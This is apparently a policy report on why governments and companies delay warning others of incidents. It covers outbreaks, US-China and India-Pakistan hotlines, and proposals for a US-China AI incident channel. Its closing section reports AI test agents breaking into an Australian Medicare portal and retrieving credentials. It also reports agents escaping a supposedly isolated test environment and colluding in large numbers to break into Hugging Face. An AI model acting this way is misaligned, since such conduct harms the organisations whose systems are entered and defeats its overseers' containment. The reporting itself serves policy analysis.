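Mexico announced its outbreak of H1N1 influenza on 23 April 2009. Rassy and Smith (2013), in *The economic impact of H1N1 on Mexico's tourist and pork sectors*, estimate that the country lost almost a million overseas visitors and about $2.8 billion in tourism over five months. It also ended the year with a pork trade deficit of $27 million. Its pork exports to Japan fell by more than 60 percent, according to Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Seventeen countries also restricted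 American pork, and China kept its ban until mid-December, according to *From isolation to revival*.

Mexico's total export figures are a less reliable guide to the penalty. They fell by 21 percent in 2009, but American exports fell by 18 percent in the same worldwide recession. The tourism losses don't show that Mexico would have done better to stay silent either. The virus had also turned up in California, so others would soon have discovered the outbreak, and tourists would have stayed away whoever announced it. With *p* close to 1, almost any help for reporting or penalty for concealment makes reporting the better choice. Mexico's openness therefore fits the model, but it doesn't show what a government does when it has a good chance of keeping its secret.

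South Africa's experience with the Omicron variant of COVID-19 shows how quickly a country can be punished for reporting. Some countries restricted travel less than a day after South African authorities confirmed the variant (BusinessLIVE, *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant*, 2021). Within days, at least 30 had done so (George Herald, 2021), though nobody yet knew how dangerous the variant was. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" and said that variants found elsewhere had met a starkly different reaction (DIRCO, *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*, 2021). WHO officials warned that such bans could deter countries from reporting future variants (The Washington Times, 2021).

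The countries imposing the bans penalize reporting even though they would also be safer if outbreaks came to light early. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) explains this as a commitment problem. Before an outbreak, every government wants others to believe that it will react with restraint. Once an outbreak is reported, it wants to protect its own population and can't be held to a promise of restraint. Countries that discover outbreaks know this, so they have a reason to hide them.

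*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop 2019) examined the timeliness of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 to separate unwillingness to report from inability, such as weak laboratories. It found that both caused delays. Better surveillance alone may therefore not be enough to make reports prompt.

Some evidence also supports the table's assumption that *c* is higher between political opponents. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025), a study of reporting to the WHO, found that travel bans during the COVID-19 pandemic were stricter between countries that were politically far apart. Economic and geographic distance mattered much less. This suggests that the heavy trade between the United States and China might not do much to soften the reaction to bad news.

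### Help and penalties

Help is easier to study than punishment because vaccine programmes have definite starting dates. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses two changes in the incentives to report meningitis in 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring vaccination for the pilgrimage. Its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries with the disease, which gave governments a reason not to report it. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their case numbers had passed an epidemic threshold.

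As expected, reporting fell under the Saudi rules and rose once vaccine depended on it. Relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5.0 percent of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year under the Saudi rules. After the vaccine change, the share of countries that reported rose by 6.2 percent a year. Measles reports, which neither change should have affected, showed no similar swings. When the researchers used measles as a comparison, the decline under the Saudi rules shrank and was only marginally significant, but the later increase remained. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger here than the evidence that restrictions discourage it. But the WHO standardised meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccine supply began, which probably explains part of the increase.

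Governments also notice who benefits from what they share. Lencucha and Bandara recount that Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 bird flu samples with WHO-affiliated laboratories after learning that drug companies were patenting modified strains. The dispute was about samples rather than first warnings, but it suggests that *b* depends on whether a government trusts others to deliver the help.

The evidence on *d* is the thinnest. Since the IHR set no penalty for silence, *d* consists of informal penalties, such as public condemnation and disbelief of the government's later statements. Two officials in Beijing lost their posts over SARS, but other governments did not impose that penalty. In the basic case, the threshold would rise from 0.53 to 0.80 if *d* were zero and fall to 0.32 if *d* were 15, so uncertainty about *d* alone can reverse the prediction.

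### The chance of discovery

In the meningitis study, reporting also fell less where silence wasn't believable. After 1988 it fell sharply in countries outside Africa's "meningitis belt" but much less in the 21 countries within it. Epidemics recur in the belt, so few outsiders would have believed that a country there had no cases.

Ge's main test concerns the IHR reform. Before the reform, the WHO needed a country's consent to publish news of an outbreak there, so a government that stayed silent was less likely to be exposed. Ge expected the reform to matter most for countries politically distant from the United States, because they can expect strict bans and little help if they report. Friendly countries can expect aid and mild restrictions, so they already had reason to report.

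Ge counted the WHO's outbreak bulletins for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and measured political distance by votes in the UN General Assembly. After the reform, bulletins about countries distant from the United States increased relative to those about countries close to it. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference. The result held when Ge removed bulletins that gave no sign of the country's cooperation, which suggests that the WHO was not just publishing more about these countries without their help.

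The size of the effect is much less certain, because the estimate becomes several times larger when the analysis allows for each country's own trend. Ge also dates the reform from 2005, two years before it took legal effect, because the WHO's conduct during SARS had already shown governments that it might speak publicly without their consent. Kluberg and colleagues found no significant change in the speed of public communication after 2007, but they studied all countries together and could easily have missed a change confined to politically isolated ones.

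Ge's mechanism requires an organisation that can learn of an event independently and is willing to publish it. The US-China incident channel has no such organisation, so the reform's apparent success is no reason to expect governments to be similarly candid when using the channel.

### Reporting in confidence

A confidential report has by far the lowest threshold in the table. Carnegie and Carson (2023), in *Scared to Share*, argue that the WHO should therefore get better at keeping secrets. They point to the IAEA, which protects sensitive information about nuclear sites and has used it to investigate suspected weapons programmes. Across 53 international organisations, those with procedures for protecting confidential information scored 0.18 higher on a 0-to-1 performance index, after allowing for age, staff numbers, field offices and independence. This correlation may arise because well-run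 organisations are more likely to have good procedures of every kind. The index also measures general performance rather than how much governments disclose.

Leaks would reduce the advantage. If a confidential report had an even chance of becoming public, its expected cost would rise from 4 to 7, and the threshold from 0.13 to 0.33. Carnegie and Carson note that the WHO suffered a cyberattack early in the COVID-19 crisis and that the United Nations is notorious for leaks.

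Secrecy protects a government less when it reports to a rival. A government that confides in the WHO can hope to keep the news from its competitors, but on a bilateral channel the competitor receives it. Secrecy would still keep the news from the press, investors and third countries. If that saved a third of the cost of 12 in the rival case, the threshold would fall from 0.71 to 8/17, or 0.47, which is still far above 0.13.

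### Waiting, ignorance and duty

The model has a government choose once between reporting and silence, but a real government can also wait. In the basic case, if officials put the chance of eventual discovery at 60 percent, silence costs 9 on average and reporting costs 8, so they should report. But suppose the chance of discovery this week is only 2 percent, and there is a 5 percent chance that the problem will end this week unnoticed. Waiting a week and then reporting costs 0.02 × 15 + 0.93 × 8, or 7.74, slightly less than reporting now. The same calculation may favour delay again next week. A government can therefore put off a report for a long time without deciding to conceal anything, which may be why the record contains so many late warnings. The example leaves out a disadvantage of delay, which is that help is usually worth less once an emergency has spread.

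Officials in the capital may also not know enough to decide whether to report. During SARS, one report marked "top secret" went unopened for about three days because nobody present had the authority to open it, according to research that Lencucha and Bandara cite. Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level, along with shortages of staff and laboratories. Provincial officials also have different incentives from the national government, because bad news may hurt their careers while any foreign help goes to the country as a whole.

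People also report out of habit. The same epidemiologists named a culture of reporting among the things that help, and a doctor or regulator who has always passed on bad news may do it again without weighing the consequences. Ge tested whether changing norms could explain the effect of the IHR reform. Reporting rose in countries with a weak rule of law, as that explanation would suggest, but the effect of political distance remained. Habit and incentive probably both matter, but habits take time to form, and the US-China incident channel is only months old.

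### What AI changes

AI probably lowers *p*, since outsiders can see less, and raises *c* between rivals, since a warning can reveal what a system can do. Existing restrictions, such as American limits on advanced chips, would do little to encourage China to give a warning unless it expected some relief from them in return. All of this makes silence more likely than in the health record.

The penalty for discovered silence, however, may be larger between rivals. A country that hides an AI intrusion into a rival's network may look as though it has launched an attack, whereas one that hides an outbreak looks dishonest. If that raised *d* from 5 to 20, the threshold would fall from 0.71 to 0.38. An early warning would also have some value to the sender, even if the recipient offered no help out of goodwill. If an American AI agent were loose in a Chinese port's computers, Chinese engineers would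 be best placed to disconnect it, which would limit the damage Beijing could blame on Washington. With *b* at 4 as well, the threshold would be 0.25.

An incident confined to the developer's own systems has neither feature. Its threshold might stay at 0.71, while the chance of discovery could be very small. Under the model, a government would therefore mostly use the channel for incidents that had already reached the other country or were about to. The rival might well have noticed those anyway, but would still need to know that the intrusion was an accident.

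## How have warning channels between hostile states worked in a crisis?

The WHO and the IAEA employ staff to receive emergency reports from governments. On the US-China incident channel, a government would have to report to its rival, which might not answer. In most of the well-known communication failures between the two countries, the US wanted to talk and China did not. These failures are therefore limited evidence of whether either government would report its own accident. The missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 is a better test.

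### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. Bill Clinton used it that year to ask Jiang Zemin to help talk Pakistan out of testing nuclear weapons, according to *A crisis in communication*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government said was a mistake. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline then went unanswered. Records from that week suggest that this was closer to a postponement of about a week. On the Monday after the bombing, White House press secretary Joe Lockhart said that President Clinton had sent a diplomatic message offering to talk by telephone when President Jiang Zemin was ready. On Thursday the Chinese ambassador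 said that Jiang was ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*. The presidents spoke on the night of 14 May, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Clinton had already apologised in public and in a letter, so Beijing had the American explanation well before the call.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. Elmgren and Koh describe unanswered hotline calls. According to Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer*, nobody used the presidential hotline, and the Chinese government answered no American calls for 24 hours. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports a delay of 12 hours before the foreign ministry responded to the American ambassador.

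To use the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries agreed to in February 2008, one capital must first ask the other for a call or video conference between senior officials on an encrypted line. Elmgren and Koh write that the link requires 48 hours' notice, but Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that the other side has 48 hours or more to respond and that officials can talk immediately if both sides are willing. The agreement therefore allows a long delay but doesn't require one. This is still a serious weakness for AI emergencies, since an out-of-control agent in a network could do a great deal of damage in two days.

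David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff would answer test calls and thank the Americans for holiday greetings, but that on sensitive subjects they promised to check with their leaders and then nothing happened. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart. In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined a call from Austin because, his ministry said, Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Beijing could be as unresponsive in quieter times. In 2021 it reportedly rebuffed Austin three times in a dispute over which Chinese official he should speak to, according to AFP's *Bad connections* (2021).

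Some calls did get through. In the autumn of 2020, Milley used the defence link to assure his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that Donald Trump was not about to start a conflict with China before the American election. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the two spoke for over an hour. Both times, Chinese leaders were worried about what the United States might do and wanted to hear from someone who knew. When Beijing declined a call in 2023, the balloon had already been shot down, and talking would mainly have let the Americans explain themselves. Beijing seems to answer when it needs the caller's information, which is encouraging for AI emergencies in which Chinese engineers would need to know what an American AI agent was doing.

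China also had something to report. It called the balloon a civilian weather balloon, while the United States said it was for spying, but in either case it was a Chinese object over American territory, and the Chinese government was well placed to explain it. According to RSIS, China at first did not answer American diplomats' questions, then shared information slowly, apparently because it did not think the matter was important. This is the closest these hotlines have come to a missing notification, and China may have misjudged how the United States would see the event.

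### Why the phone goes unanswered

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for China's reluctance. Only the top leaders can decide how to respond to the United States, and they may take days. A junior official who talks to foreigners in the meantime risks being accused of being under foreign influence. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, and they might lose that chance by talking too soon. And Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near their coast, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed.

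The need for top-level approval would slow any channel, including one for AI. The seatbelt objection might matter less for AI, because a channel for AI accidents does not imply that China accepts American military patrols. But China could make a similar complaint about American AI companies if it thought an easy way to apologise made them careless.

American officials placed the call in all of these episodes, so the episodes are weak evidence of how they would treat a warning from Beijing. They might answer at once and still not believe the warning.

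### The BrahMos launch

India and Pakistan have had an agreement to warn each other of nuclear-weapon accidents since 2007. The Early Notification Convention leaves reporting such accidents to each state's discretion, so the two governments went further than most. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (Ministry of External Affairs, India) requires each to notify the other "immediately" of any accident relating to its nuclear weapons that could cause harmful fallout in both countries or start a nuclear war between them. It limits this duty to accidents that may send a significant radioactive release across the border or "have security implication" for the other country. Each government must also act in ways that reduce the chance of misinterpretation. For urgent messages, the agreement names two hotlines, one between the foreign secretaries (the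 countries' senior diplomats) and one between the heads of military operations.

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistani air defence detected a fast object over India, according to the Pakistani military statement reprinted in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The object, a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile with no warhead, turned towards Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. India's foreign secretary did not use the hotline that day, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024). Pakistan's military announced the intrusion at a news conference on 10 March. India acknowledged it on 11 March, about 48 hours after the launch, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022).

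In its statement, India called the incident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Kadidal (2022) reported that in August the Indian air force announced it had dismissed three officers who caused the launch by departing from standard procedure. The first official account needed correcting, as it had with SARS and Fukushima. A government lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

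The 2007 agreement probably did not apply, because the duty to notify begins with an accident "relating to nuclear weapons" and the missile carried none. Pakistan could argue that the BrahMos is nuclear-capable, as one of its officials told Reuters, and that an unexplained missile raises the risk of nuclear war whatever it carries. The Indian lawyer's remark about war supports the second point. But treating every missile that might carry a nuclear warhead as a nuclear weapon is a stretch, and the Stimson Center regards the agreement as still untested.

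The agreement may also have expired before the launch. It runs for five years at a time, and both governments must consent to each extension. When the Indian High Commission in Islamabad announced another five years, it gave 20 February 2017 as the end of the previous term. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the new term as 2017–2022. That term would have ended 17 days before the launch. It is unclear whether the governments renewed the agreement, although the Stimson Center still counted it among their existing agreements in 2024.

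A separate agreement from 2005 requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but it covers only planned tests and leaves out cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Pakistan had proposed including them, but India declined, according to the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank.

India therefore broke no clear rule, but it could have called Pakistan without one. Pakistan had almost certainly seen the missile, so India had little to gain from silence, and a mistaken retaliation could have been disastrous. Judged only by what it stood to gain or lose, India should have called at once. It is not publicly known how much of the two days India spent establishing the facts and how much it spent deciding what to admit. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the missile had come in a period of relative calm and done little damage. A government that loses control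 of an AI agent could face the same choice about whether to warn a rival, while knowing much less about where the agent had gone.

### Notices that survive a rupture

The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange written notices, look much more dependable than these hotlines. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, then the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. When Russia fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, American officials said Moscow had notified them shortly beforehand through the nuclear risk reduction channel.

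India and Pakistan have had similar success exchanging lists of their nuclear facilities, which they have promised not to attack. They have done this every 1 January since 1992, and the 2024 exchange was the 33rd in a row. They continued through a military standoff in 2001–2002, the 2008 Mumbai attacks and the 2019 Balakot crisis.

It is tempting to conclude that scheduled, low-cost notices survive political ruptures while emergency calls fail. The record is less tidy.

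| Channel | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India-Pakistan facility lists | Repeated crises since 1992 | Exchanged every year |
| Russian launch notices | Suspension of New START, 2023 | Continued |
| Russian data notices under New START | Suspension of New START, 2023 | Stopped |
| India-Pakistan missile test notices | Indian submarine-launched test, 2016 | India sent none |
| US-China maritime safety talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China cancelled them |
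| US-China presidential call | Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Took place a week later |
| US-China defence link | Fear of American attack, 2020 | Worked |
| US-China defence link | Balloon, 2023 | China declined the call |
| India-Pakistan foreign secretaries' hotline | BrahMos launch, 2022 | India did not call |

The strongest counterexample is the New START data notices, which were routine messages about the location and status of missiles and bombers. They travelled through the same centres as the launch notices, yet Moscow ended them with a single decision. The difference may be who benefits. A launch notice protects the country that fires the missile, because the other side might otherwise take the launch for an attack. The data notices mainly helped the United States keep track of Russian forces, so Russia could punish Washington by withholding them.

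The same reasoning applies to the maritime talks, which Washington has usually wanted more than Beijing has, so Beijing can cancel them to show displeasure while losing little. It did much the same after the Belgrade bombing, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China would suspend high-level military exchanges and postpone arms control consultations. The exchange of facility lists has survived because the lists omit newly built sites and seldom change, so sending them reveals almost nothing.

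A routine notice is therefore likely to survive if stopping it would hurt the sender, or if it reveals very little. This explanation fits the few cases in the table, but nobody has tested it on a larger set. For AI, it suggests that countries are more likely to keep sending messages such as "this agent is ours and we did not mean to send it" than to keep exchanging data about their models, because such messages would protect the sender from retaliation, while regular data exchanges would mostly inform a competitor.

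### Proposals for an AI channel

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, international strategy researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, set out principles for a channel after the Beijing summit of May 2026, before the two governments had agreed to establish one. They want it to be bilateral, voluntary, run by civilian agencies and focused narrowly on technical facts about incidents. Officials would keep it working through regular exchanges outside emergencies. It would cover shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control and the theft or misuse of models by non-state groups. Other channels would handle clearly hostile acts by either government.

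One proposal is for the State Department to run the American end of a US-China channel for AI emergencies, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI companies' models for the government. The Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator.

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think military channels are more vulnerable to political shocks. The record supports this only modestly. China's president and foreign ministry were slow to respond in 1999 and 2001, and the hotline that India didn't use in 2022 connects two civilian officials. A better argument for the civilian agencies is that they employ people who understand AI models. Elmgren and Koh hope these experts could exchange technical messages without first going up the political chain, but Freeman and McFarland say Chinese officials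 are afraid to do that.

Another difficulty is that the channel would exclude questions of who was responsible. That might make officials more willing to talk, but in the port example, Beijing would most urgently want to know whose agent it was and whether anyone had sent it on purpose. Until Beijing had answers, it could not tell whether the intrusion belonged on the channel. The rules would have to let a government say "this was ours" without accepting legal responsibility.

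Routine use of hotlines is also disputed. RSIS argues for keeping them for true emergencies so that Beijing comes to see them as a legitimate last resort. Sedney's experience gives little support to either side. Years of test calls and holiday greetings did not persuade Chinese officials to take the difficult calls, but there is no sign that fewer greetings would have helped. Regular messages would at least reveal a dead line or an out-of-date contact, a real concern because most countries' emergency contact points fail to confirm the IAEA's tests.

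In September 2026 IAPS published a fuller plan, which Elmgren wrote with Sarah Godek. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the maritime talks, formally the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. It would have four jobs:

- agreeing definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notification
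- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee specialised subgroups, which would include industry representatives and technical officials. Unlike the earlier proposal, this one involves the armed forces. Some subgroups would deal with military matters, and existing defence channels would handle military AI problems in the physical world.

Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such dialogues when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The maritime talks support this only in part. The Chinese delegation failed to appear in 2020 after a dispute over the agenda, and China cancelled the 2022 round. But the talks resumed in April 2024, according to the Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call*, and took place again in Shanghai a year later. Freeman and McFarland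 find a similar pattern more widely, with China breaking off contact during a crisis and negotiating readily afterwards. On this evidence, the dialogue would be better suited to agreeing definitions and reviewing past incidents than to carrying a warning while relations were breaking down.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, July 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander made an even more modest proposal, that technical experts from the two governments regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side making concessions in return for the other's. The experts would discuss cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure, but not export controls or Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was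 more than the next round of talks could achieve, though they left room for the governments to promise to contact each other about urgent developments between meetings.

MacCarthy and Schonander give the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as a cautionary example. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. By September the governments had agreed to a channel for incidents, which was more than MacCarthy and Schonander expected, but their advice still applies. A technical warning that arrives on time will be of little use if the people at either end can't understand it. The proposal's weakness is that experts can get to know each other well and still lack permission to speak in an emergency.

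Sceptics doubt that better design can solve the problem. Pacific Forum argues that another hotline would create false hope, and that Washington would do better to rehearse how its own agencies would coordinate in a crisis with China. For AI, that would include deciding in advance who may approve a warning to Beijing. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, said the alert system was easily achievable but it was uncertain whether the governments would use it effectively. He also noted that the private sector was missing from it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful in the same article. He argued that the system needs only a recognition of shared vulnerabilities, and that named contacts and agreed categories would help officials establish facts and intentions early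 in a crisis.

Some American politicians and analysts want an AI crisis hotline with China. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed one modelled on the line between Washington and Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The Americans and Soviets used theirs dozens of times, but each feared a surprise nuclear attack by the other. China may not feel the same urgency about AI until it has suffered a serious incident of its own.

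The Moscow line began as a written link so that leaders had time to read a message and consider their reply, a feature that would be easy to copy. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text-based line to Beijing on which the recipient could acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A junior Chinese official might be able to do that without waiting for the leadership. A text line suits notifications better than a telephone does, because the sender can pass on the essential facts even if the other government refuses to talk. It would not have helped Pakistan in 2022, when India had a working hotline but sent nothing.

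## How were the first cross-border AI incidents reported?

In 2026 several American companies found that AI agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computers. These incidents offer the first direct evidence of how people report AI failures across borders, but no government is publicly known to have warned a rival about one yet. In the best-documented case, an American company wrote to a government agency in Australia, a close US ally. The message went straight from a company to a foreign government, so it was neither a notification between governments nor a domestic incident report.

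### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing a model that it did not intend to release. One task was to research how much the Australian government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about national health insurance that belonged to the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

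The harm seems to have been small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. Marles also called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

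Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion at the time. The government has promised to investigate why its security agencies missed it. OpenAI found it only because a different incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July prompted it to look back through billions of earlier runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare access by 12 August.

OpenAI then waited four weeks. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Measured in a single time zone, the whole delay was 83 days, and OpenAI had known about the access for at least the last 29 of them. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email.

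OpenAI apologised for both the access and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. The company said it had wanted to give the government a full account and had needed time to investigate (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

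This explanation is plausible, because nobody in Canberra had noticed the access and a company determined to hide it could have sent nothing. In that respect OpenAI did better than governments usually have in nuclear and health emergencies, where outsiders tended to raise the alarm first.

OpenAI passed up several chances to disclose the Medicare breach sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September, and its head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, met senior Australian officials on 14 September. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that neither seems to have mentioned the breach. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models that "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain". It disclosed several other incidents that day, but not the Medicare breach.

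Security researchers often wait to disclose a website's flaw publicly until its owner has fixed it, which may explain the omission on 16 September. That practice would not explain silence in a private meeting, though Altman and O'Leary may not have heard about the breach themselves.

The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But the company's statement of 28 September, which Gibson (2026) quotes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have been using the word in two senses, but the later statement makes the intrusion look more serious. Governments' first reports have also tended to understate how serious an incident was.

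The same review turned up activity at three other Australian bodies, which OpenAI told on different days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports and company statements, gives the dates as 10 September for the Victorian health department, 18 September for the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and 24 September for the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the institute, OpenAI's agents had tried to get round the access controls and failed. The company thought the data they did obtain was public, so it judged the incident to be below its threshold for disclosure. Services Australia had heard about a successful break-in two weeks before the institute was told. On 2 October OpenAI revealed an intrusion at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*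 (2026).

### Two weeks in Canberra

In late November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. They show that the news also moved slowly once it reached Australia.

OpenAI's email went to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Katy Gallagher, the government services minister, said in Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) that many of the messages sent there are hoaxes. The cybersecurity team picked up the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

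On Monday the team began checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's information security chief told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The same day, Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email, Information Age found.

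OpenAI's choice of words probably contributed to this. It had reported a "security vulnerability", and the staff tested whether the flaw existed, as security teams normally do. It was more urgent to find out what the agent had done and whether it was still doing it. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the agency and supply evidence, but the first technical discussion took place twelve days later, on 22 September. Until then, Gallagher said, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing.

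The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. A government that receives a warning can therefore have its own reasons to delay disclosure. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, after a phone call with Altman. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had written to a public mailbox.

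| Stage | Canberra dates | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1 | OpenAI |
| First reading to prime minister's office | 11 to about 19 September | 8 | Services Australia, then the signals directorate |
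| Prime minister's office to public | About 19 to 24 September | 5 | The government |
| Total | 19 June to 24 September | 97 | |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days and the Australian government for 14. Albanese's complaint was fair, but the nine days between the inbox and the prime minister's office would also be far too long in an AI emergency. Faster reporting by the developer would not have shortened that delay.

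The two sides also gave the public no agreed account of what had happened. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a data source that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the episode was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs at the time. OpenAI later said that its model ran commands and retrieved credentials, which the open data source does not explain. If a company and a friendly government could leave this much in doubt after three months, two rivals would be unlikely to agree on the facts within hours.

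### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers store and share models and code. OpenAI agents broke into its systems on 9 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The agents were taking a test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and they searched for information that would help them finish it.

The victim reported first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, disclosed an intrusion detected earlier that week and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. The company was still working out whether the intrusion had affected its customers' data and did not know whose agent it was. It also reported the incident to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's post and twelve days after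 the break-in.

Three accounts differ on how OpenAI found out that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but all agree that Hugging Face knew first. Fortune reported that OpenAI apparently did not know until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which drew on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, reported that OpenAI's own investigation led it to ask Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and that it learned Hugging Face had already done so. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and after the FBI had heard about it.

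This order of events would cause trouble between rivals. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had asked Washington on 14 July whether the intruder was American. An official who checked with OpenAI might have received a sincere denial and passed it on. A week later the denial would have proved false, and Beijing could not have known it was an honest mistake. A careful official would have replied that the American government did not know yet and would keep asking.

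In its first statement, OpenAI blamed two of its models, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The two accounts are compatible, since many agents can run on one model, but anyone who read only the first would have thought the attack was much smaller.

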